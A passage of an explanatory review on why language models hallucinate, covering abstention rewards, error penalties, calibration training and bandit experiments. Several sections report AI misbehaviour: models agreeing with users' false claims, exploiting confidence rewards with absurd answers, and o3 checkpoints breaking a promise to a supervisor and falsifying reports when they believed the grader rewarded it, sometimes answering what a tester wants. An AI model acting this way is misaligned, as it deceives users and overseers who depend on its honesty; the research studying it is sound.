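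Even with an ideal reward model, someone has to decide how much to reward an honest admission of ignorance. With p_C at 1 and p_W at 0, the threshold for guessing is p_A. "I don't know" is a true statement when the learner doesn't know, so a reward model that approved every true statement would set p_A to 1, and no guess could earn more than abstaining on average. A reward model that approved only correct answers to the question would set p_A to 0, and any guess with some chance of being correct would earn more than abstaining on average.

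### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give zero points for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues centre their argument on this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They first explain why a model has gaps in its knowledge, and then why later training doesn't teach it to admit them.

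The first part concerns pretraining, the initial round of learning from text. Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain small probability and an error otherwise. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the cutoff.

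The proof covers the two ways the classifier can be wrong. If the classifier labels a falsehood valid, the model must give that falsehood a substantial probability and will sometimes produce it. If the classifier labels truths as errors, the model gives each one little probability. A calibrated model still has to spread the right total probability over its low-probability statements, so most of what is left goes to falsehoods.

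Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contained no errors. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

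A model that doesn't know the answer can abstain, but right-or-wrong grading gives it no reason to. Abstaining scores zero, while the best guess has some chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

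Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, asks a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while an answer that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know," gets 3 or 4. As in the first worked example, a wrong answer would then earn more than an abstention.

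Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, though not training rewards themselves, influence training because developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. That is plausible, though they don't measure how strong the effect is. The link is more direct when developers train on verifiable rewards, since a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero during training itself.

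Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how little it would take to change a ranking:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins. If each error cost even a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would win.

### Charging for errors

A grader who gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error sets the threshold at

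λ / (1 + λ)

This is the earlier formula with rewards in place of approval rates. It is often called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and a penalty of zero gives right-or-wrong grading.

The threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the three rewards, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change it. A grader can therefore get the same effect without negative marks by giving an abstention λ/(1 + λ) points and an error 0. The reward model with approval rates of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 is equivalent to a penalty of 1, because its approval rate for abstentions is halfway between the other two.

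Error penalties are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add the "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and nobody has to agree on one correct penalty. They want developers to rewrite the main benchmarks this way, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison.

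When GPT-5-mini was shown an open rubric with no penalty for errors, it stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given before, so it had evidently been abstaining on questions it was less likely to answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced the accuracy of all four models, and Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. With an openly stated penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

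They claim that the safeguard also helps when errors are not penalized. In that condition, however, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so part of the improvement may come from using a different safeguard.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make it decide well when to abstain. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response to stated penalties, which went up to 100, when it tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

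### Training with three rewards

Several teams have therefore added the penalty to the training reward. Their experiments mostly use questions with known answers, so they test the threshold with nearly accurate grading rather than a typical reward model.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on questions from the CRAG benchmark. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The other differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

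GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-level reward gives both −1, so training favours neither. The three-level reward puts the abstention above the average and the wrong answer below it, so training makes abstention more likely.

These are the results on CRAG for Llama3.1-8B, which had retrieved documents to consult:

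| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-level reward got nearly all of them wrong.

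Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

These figures allow a rough check of the rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6 points, so about 63% of the lost answers would have been right. The first step fits less well, because it should have removed answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, but only about 13% of the lost answers would have been. Each row is a separately trained model, so some of this is noise.

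Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. But they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same quantity that a reward of 0 trains a model to maximize. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 against 49.2.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty instead, in a method they named Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty λ, on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it got fewer than 1% wrong, and with a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

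The same method had a weaker effect on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

### What abstention costs

A higher threshold is expected to reduce the number of right answers. In the mathematics experiment, a penalty of 1 reduced right answers by about one percentage point and wrong ones by about five. A penalty of 10 reduced right answers by about 26 points and wrong ones by less than nine. The larger penalty is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but it is unsuitable for someone who wants help with homework.

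Abstaining on every puzzle can be close to the best policy or a serious failure, depending on what the model could have scored by answering. It was a failure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of 20. Abstaining on everything scores zero, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the penalty of 20. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than about 95% likely to be right, and the model could have learned to solve many easy puzzles more reliably than that.

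A similar collapse did much less harm in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
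|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at the lowest reward, as the rule predicts, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Granite then went from never abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards. Always abstaining earned it 0.30 points on average, only slightly less than the 0.32 or so it would have earned had it kept answering the 21% of questions it answered at a reward of 0. Qwen knew more and kept answering. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

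The results for Granite and Qwen suggest why no single reward for abstaining suits every model. Granite was right about half the time, so a 50% threshold fell in the middle of its range, and a small change in the reward affected most of its answers. Qwen was above the threshold more often.

Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics, where Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training and 0% after. GRPO can reinforce an abstention only if one appears in a group of sampled answers. With eight answers per group, that would happen about once in 400 groups, so the model had almost no chance to learn that abstaining was rewarded.

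Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first training Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They compare this favourably with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. The result looks much worse against the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which got 66% right and 34% wrong. Adding the "I don't know" examples reduced right answers by 31 percentage points and wrong ones by only 8. About four fifths of the extra abstentions therefore replaced answers that would have been right, although the reward favoured abstaining only when the chance of being right was below 25%.

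Choosing the examples more carefully did not help. When the team replaced the correct answers only on questions that Granite had got wrong, the model ended up with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions. The team blames the large share of abstentions in the examples, from which the model never recovered.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to discourage unnecessary abstention by using the other answers in each group. It adds a bonus for abstaining when most of the attempted answers are wrong and a penalty when most are right. With the ordinary three-level reward, a fixed threshold already leads the model to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones, so the paper's argument that this reward treats all questions as equally difficult isn't quite right. The adjustment keeps the threshold at one half and strengthens the incentive on both sides of it. In a single training run,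 it beat the ordinary reward on 17 of 31 test datasets, a modest gain.

Another way to recover answers lost to abstention is to pass the question to a less cautious model. Mohamadi and colleagues asked their most cautious mathematics model first and, whenever a model abstained, tried the next most cautious, ending with the model trained without a penalty. This chain got 90% of problems right, using an average of 1.6 models per problem. It got the other 10% wrong, so most of the errors that abstaining had prevented returned.

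### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could also answer every question and say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to do this by subtracting a Brier score from the correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the squared gap between that reward and the model's stated confidence, c. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c².

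For an answer with probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²

The learner maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, so that c equals q. The expected reward is then q², which increases with q, so the learner also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.2 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%.

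Training on the Brier score alone would be a mistake. A learner that honestly reported 60% confidence would have an expected score of −0.24, while one that gave a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards can be exploited this way. The combined reward is safe only if the Brier term has a weight of 1 or less. At a weight of 2, a learner with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.08 for an honest attempt, so the absurd answer scores higher. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards did exploit them on some questions.

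Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the threshold for guessing. Stating a confidence of 70% is like taking a series of tests, one for each possible error penalty, and answering only where the threshold is below 70%. The confidence reward is the sum of the scores, with a suitable weight on each test. In Damani and colleagues' version, the weight on the test with threshold t is 2(1 − t), so tests with smaller penalties count more.

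Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several documents, some of which they had removed. With their reward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 when training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On six other datasets, the gap was still large, at 21 points instead of 46.

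A well-calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence. Someone still has to decide which answers to withhold, and calibration doesn't help a user who ignores the reported confidence.

### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, but early attempts to make one model follow a threshold stated in its prompt had little success. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on mathematics, changing the stated penalty moved the abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a range of 34 points across their separately trained models.

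*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to GRPO. If half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 1 and −9 with a penalty of 9. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the adjusted scores are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can affect the scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those groups were rare.

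He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few questions with a 99% threshold could dominate training, because the penalty at that threshold is 99. They therefore gradually shrank all three rewards for high thresholds during training. Shrinking them by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged.

In their October 2026 results, a single 4-billion-parameter model responded to the accuracy requested in its prompt. As that target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the earlier methods hardly changed. The new model learned to be more careful, but not careful enough to reach the 90% target, which it missed by nine points.

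## Do language models given reward feedback behave as predicted?

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on six language models. Each model repeatedly chose between two replies and was told which ones were approved. As the theory predicts, the models became reliably honest only where honest replies were approved more than half the time and dishonest replies less than half. However, learners without the one-axis belief would produce much the same pattern.

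### Agree or correct

In each round, a simulated user stated something false, such as "I think the earth is flat, right?" The model replied AGREE or CORRECT, and a program randomly scored the reply 1 or 0. The approval rate, or probability of scoring 1, was p_T for correcting the user, the truthful answer, and p_F for agreeing, the false one.

The instructions told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check its history for what the environment rewarded. That history covered only the last ten rounds.

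Xu and colleagues tested all 100 combinations of ten values for each approval rate. They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds, for 50 rounds per run, and scored only the last ten rounds. They measured the share of unsafe choices (agreeing with the user) and the switching rate, which is how often the model changed its choice between consecutive rounds. The models were Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

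| Approval rates | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p_T > 0.5 > p_F | Settles on correcting | Median unsafe share near zero in all six models, with little spread |
| p_F > 0.5 > p_T | Settles on agreeing | Agreed almost every time |
| Both above 0.5 | Locks in to either | Unsafe share varied widely, and models often kept agreeing |
| Both below 0.5 | Keeps switching | Unsafe share varied widely, and switching rates were the highest |

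The first two rows are a weak test of the theory because an informed learner would make the same choices. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other two rows.

Xu and colleagues interpret the wide spread in the third row as a sign of multiple equilibria, where chance and starting beliefs decide how each run ends. But that row combines settings where correcting wins more approval with settings where agreeing does, and this mix could produce a wide spread without multiple equilibria. An informed learner would never agree in the first group and always agree in the second, so its unsafe share would vary as widely as possible. Better evidence for multiple equilibria would be some runs ending in steady agreement and others in steady correction at the same pair of rates.

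The switching in the fourth row is harder to reconcile with an informed learner, which already knows both rates and would never switch. Xu and colleagues write that their experiments definitively rule out standard equilibrium models, but the switching rules out only an informed learner. Nobody would expect these models to be informed learners, because they had to estimate both rates from ten noisy scores in their prompts.

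The experiment is also only an indirect test of hallucination. The models never had to write an answer, and they presumably knew that the earth is round. The one-axis assumption suits a choice between agreeing and correcting better than a choice between polish and truth. The models learned only from the prompt, and no model's weights changed. Xu and colleagues defend this by citing research that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference.

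They also did not measure the one-axis belief. They assume that the models already hold it because earlier training on human preferences taught the models to equate satisfying users with agreeing with them. The experiment records only choices, so the belief has to be inferred from those.

### A rule with no beliefs

A much simpler agent also switches often when both approval rates are low. It repeats its last choice if that choice won approval and switches if not. Psychologists call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift", and it needs no picture of the reward. Xu and colleagues do not consider this rule, and the calculations below are not in their paper.

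When both rates are 0.2, this agent fails 80% of the time, so it switches on 80% of steps. When both are 0.8, it switches on 20%. A high switching rate in the low-approval region is therefore not evidence for a one-axis belief.

A one-axis learner that remembers only its latest outcome gives a false answer after a point for polish and a true one after a point for truth. It therefore follows the repeat-or-switch rule, repeating an approved answer and switching after a rejected one. The two explanations differ only in how much the learner remembers.

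The experiment's memory of ten outcomes lies between the two extremes. With p_T at 0.4 and p_F at 0.2, the long-run predictions are:

| Learner | False answers | Steps with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Informed learner | 0% | 0% |
| One-axis, full memory | 25% | 26% |
| One-axis, last ten outcomes | 36% | 31% |
| Repeat-or-switch | 43% | 69% |

This experiment should therefore be compared with 36%, not the theory's 25%. With about 100 scored choices per setting, 36% is hard to distinguish from 43%. The switching rate separates the two rules much better. Xu and colleagues report that it was highest in this region but do not compare it with a predicted value.

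A short memory also weakens lock-in. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, a one-axis learner with full memory can hallucinate forever. If it remembers only ten outcomes, a hallucinating learner has on average six points for polish and four for truth, so a little bad luck can switch it to truthful answers. In the long run, it answers falsely only about 9% of the time. Models that were still agreeing after 50 rounds were therefore not necessarily locked in permanently.

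The repeat-or-switch rule fails elsewhere. Where correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing less than half, the rule predicts a median unsafe share of about 25%, because the agent switches to agreeing whenever a correction is rejected. The six models' unsafe shares were near zero. Where those odds are reversed, the rule predicts about 75%, but the models agreed almost every time. In both cases, the models must have been using more than their latest score.

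The flexible learner, which keeps a separate estimate for each answer, can still produce roughly the same four regions if its memory is short. Suppose it estimates that an answer it has not tried recently would win approval half the time. It will tend to keep its current answer while that answer wins approval more than half the time, and to switch when it wins less often. The cutoff is again one half, but here it comes from the estimate for the answer not tried recently and does not require assuming that the two approval rates sum to one.

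A fixed history in the prompt could distinguish these learners. Suppose the history contains eight false answers, six of them approved, and two true answers, both approved. The last answer in it is false and was rejected.

- The one-axis learner counts six points for polish and four for truth, so it gives a false answer.
- The learner with separate estimates sees that truth won twice out of twice and falsehood six times out of eight, so it tells the truth.
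- The repeat-or-switch agent has just failed with a false answer, so it tells the truth too.

Researchers would need to vary the order and the wording, but the test requires no training and only a few thousand short prompts.

### What models do in bandit tasks

Psychologists and economists study repeated choices like these with bandit tasks, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at unknown rates. The options usually have neutral names, so these tasks show how models respond to feedback when nothing suggests that the options are opposites.

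In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. In one condition, each planet yielded gold 25% of the time. Both rates are below one half, so this condition falls in the cycling region. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds at each of four randomness settings.

The repeat-or-switch rule predicts a switch after every failure, and a one-axis learner with full memory would switch after about 56% of failures. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of failures and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In 90% to 97% of games, the model chose one planet at least 80% of the time. Both rules predict a roughly even split, and people playing a similar game chose the two options about equally often.

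Wang and colleagues explain this persistence with a standard learning model, in which each outcome moves the player's estimate of an option part of the way towards the latest result. The fitted models learned slowly and almost always chose the option with the higher estimate. The explanation depends on all estimates starting at zero. An option that has given a reward even once keeps an estimate above zero, so it continues to look better than one that has never given a reward. A player that expected untried options to give a reward half the time would leave an option that did so only 25% of the time.

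These results do not fit well with Experiment I, where models switched most when both rates were low, possibly because AGREE and CORRECT are opposites, so failure with one suggests success with the other, while the two planets are unrelated. That would support Xu and colleagues' view that models treat honesty and agreement as a single axis. But the experiments also differed in their instructions, their models and the amount of history provided. Running one prompt with both pairs of labels would help show whether the labels explain the difference.

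Other studies have found that models stick with early choices. In *TextBandit* (2025), small models tended to keep exploiting an option they had first picked at random. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B and 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes over-exploiting known rewards as a common default among language models. This habit could keep a model hallucinating when both answers are often approved, even if the model has no mistaken belief about how the two approval rates are related.

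There is also evidence for very short memories. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared the choices of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with three simple rules. Each model played in two versions, one as an ordinary chat and one that listed the full history in every prompt. Averaged over four tasks, these were the ranges across the four combinations of model and version:

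| Rule | Choices that matched |
|---|---|
| Choose whatever paid more in the last round | 78–91% |
| Repeat after a gain, otherwise switch | 62–88% |
| Choose whatever has paid more on average | 51–67% |

In one task, option A paid 6 or nothing and option B paid 9 or nothing. B paid more on average, and exactly one option paid in each round. In the chat version, both models always chose the option that had paid in the previous round, and they chose B only about half the time. Unlike Xu and colleagues' models, these models also saw what the other option would have paid, so the results are relevant to memory but provide little evidence about exploration.

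Other models behave more like the informed learner. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that five models outscored people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks with different gains and losses.

Reasoning before answering also changes how models explore. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same games, testing the models with "thinking" on and off. In a ten-round game with two options, thinking raised the models' directed exploration (choosing an option because its value is uncertain) to human levels. In a harder game with four options whose values drifted, the models still explored less effectively than people.

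Directed exploration is evidence against a one-axis belief, at least in that game. A one-axis learner has no reason to seek out the less familiar option, so a model that does must be treating the two payoffs as at least partly separate. Xu and colleagues did not compare the same model with thinking on and off. That comparison would show whether reasoning removes the lock-in they observed.

Researchers can also test more directly for beliefs about hidden structure. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a task in which the correct responses changed without warning, and checked whether people and models inferred the underlying structure from sparse feedback. Larger models inferred it in a greater share of sessions. A similar design could check whether feedback on one answer changes what a model expects from the other answer.

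### Do models act on beliefs about their grader?

The theory also assumes that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the reward model approves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what a model believed and observing whether its behaviour changed. The paper uses "grader" for anything that scores a model's output, including a reward model.

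The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set showed an AI following the preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader rewards, the grader's supposed preferences were influencing it.

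The team applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other.

A second experiment tested honesty with a coding task. The model needed a tool to finish the task, but first had to promise a supervisor not to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

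| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that some models act on their beliefs about the grader. However, it comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

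The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also gives a reason for caution about Experiment I. The team tried stating the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of training the models on documents. This detected an influence on behaviour but did not reproduce the increase from the early to the late checkpoint. Adding one line of metadata to the prompt could also reverse GPT-5.5's apparent preference. In two comparisons, the model went from leaning towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points to leaning slightly the other way. Højmark and colleagues suspect that models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests and respond to what they think the tester wants. Xu and colleagues' prompt told the models that they were in a reinforcement learning experiment.

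The documents in the honesty experiment presented honesty and finishing the task as a trade-off, with the grader on one side and the leadership on the other. Because the researchers supplied something like a one-axis picture, we cannot tell from the results whether a model would form one from reward feedback.

The same method could test for the one-axis belief with documents that don't mention truth. One copy of the model would learn that the grader usually approves polished answers, and the other that it rarely does. Both would then choose between a plain true answer and "I don't know". If the model takes approval of polish to imply disapproval of truth, the first copy should choose the true answer less often than the second. If it treats the two approval rates as independent, both copies should choose the true answer about equally often.

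## Does reinforcement learning follow the same rule?

Reinforcement learning follows the informed learner's rule on a single prompt with two answers. It moves the learner towards whichever answer the reward model approves more often, with no cutoff at one half. Hallucination can persist even when the reward model favours truthful answers, for reasons that do not require a one-axis belief.

### One prompt and two answers

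Let π_T and π_F be the shares of the learner's answers that are true and false. Training adjusts the log-odds of truth, x = ln(π_T/π_F), and the expected reward is

J = π_T p_T + π_F p_F

When x rises slightly, π_T rises by π_T π_F times as much and π_F falls by the same amount. The slope of the expected reward, known as the policy gradient, is therefore

dJ/dx = π_T π_F (p_T − p_F)

As long as the learner still gives both answers, the sign of the gradient depends only on which answer has the higher approval rate. In the lock-in example, with approval rates of 0.8 for truth and 0.6 for falsehood, a one-axis learner that hallucinates 90% of the time would keep hallucinating. In reinforcement learning, the gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, so training makes truth more likely. Rates of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same gradient, and the one-axis learner's cycling disappears. With rates of 0.6 for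 truth and 0.8 for falsehood, the gradient always points to falsehood, whereas a one-axis learner with no initial preference had a 23% chance of settling on truth.

Adding 5 to every reward raises both terms in the bracket by 5, so this changes nothing. The choice of reference answer also matters much less. In the earlier example where changing the reference moved one reward model through three regions, the gap between the approval rates was 0.08, 0.10 and 0.08. Truthfulness increases in all three cases, slightly faster in the second.

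*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) proves the corresponding result for GRPO. If GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of n answers, the expected push towards truth is (n − 1) π_T π_F (p_T − p_F). Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the push but not its direction, as long as every reward is 1 or 0. The paper also cites Rad and colleagues, who found that training against an unreliable automatic checker pushes the model towards wrong answers if and only if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, which is the same condition as for the informed learner.

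### When the learner rarely tries the truth

The factor π_T π_F is 0.25 when the learner gives both answers equally often and about 0.01 when only 1% of its answers are true, so the gradient is about 25 times weaker in the second case. If each training step follows the average gradient, then compared with a learner that starts with 10% true answers, one that starts with 1% takes about 8 times as long to reach an even split, and one that starts with 0.1% takes about 76 times as long.

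In GRPO the average is weak because only a few groups provide any training signal about truth. If 1% of sampled answers are true, the chance that a group of eight contains a true one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other groups, GRPO reinforces the approved wordings of the falsehood and discourages the rejected ones. Those adjustments cancel out, so the odds of a true answer don't change. A prompt would need about 13 groups, on average, before a true answer appeared, and Bottman and Oblomkov's main runs went through each prompt only once or twice. With groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance that a group contains a true answer rises to 47%.

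Even then, a true answer is reinforced only if the reward model happens to approve it. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is true, and the reward model approves true answers at a rate of 0.8 and false ones at 0.6. When it approves the true answer, that answer's adjusted score averages +0.35 before any division by the standard deviation. When it rejects the true answer, which happens one time in five, the score averages −0.53. The true answer still gains on average across groups, but a single rejection can undo more than the gain from one approval.

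The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same dependence for behaviours in general. Under GRPO, a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch in proportion to its share of the answers times its average advantage. For truthful answers, the advantage is π_F (p_T − p_F), which gives the formula above. Beam's developers compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs, and found that they predicted changes in a behaviour more accurately when they combined its initial share with its advantage.

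This resembles the flexible learner's problem, which is that it can represent both approval rates but may never try the truthful answer. The policy-gradient learner always keeps some chance of giving that answer, though over a few hundred steps this may make little practical difference.

### The pull of the starting model

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can also preserve a habit of hallucinating. In the standard objective, as Liu and colleagues give it, the penalty is a weight β multiplied by the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting one. With two answers, the learner comes to rest where

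ln(π_T/π_F) = ln(starting odds of truth) + (p_T − p_F)/β

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a choice between answering and abstaining, but it works for any two options.

Suppose the approval rates are 0.8 for the true answer and 0.6 for the false one, the penalty weight is 0.1, and the starting model gives the false answer nine times as often as the true one. The reward adds 0.2/0.1 = 2 to the log-odds of the true answer, which multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds of the false answer fall from 9 to about 1.2, so about 55% of answers remain false however long training lasts.

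| Penalty weight | False answers after full training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically none |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 86% |

Rates of 0.6 and 0.4, which lie in the truth-only region, would give identical results. At those rates, the one-axis learner would eventually stop hallucinating, but the penalised learner would still give false answers 55% of the time. The reward model's preference for truth guarantees only that the share of true answers ends higher than it began.

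Che and colleagues put typical penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.05, so the 55% case uses a heavier penalty than usual. Small margins are still a problem within that range. At a weight of 0.05, 77% of answers would be false if the reward model approved true answers only 5 percentage points more often than false ones. Adding a constant to the rewards still makes no difference, but multiplying them by one now does. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the resting point as dividing the penalty weight by ten.

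### Updates on other prompts

Prompts also interfere with one another because they share the same weights. For a small step, Bottman and Oblomkov approximate the change in log-odds on one prompt as the sum of the pushes from all the prompts in the batch, each multiplied by the overlap between its prompt's gradient and the gradient of the prompt being measured. The overlap measures how far an update on one prompt moves the answer to the other.

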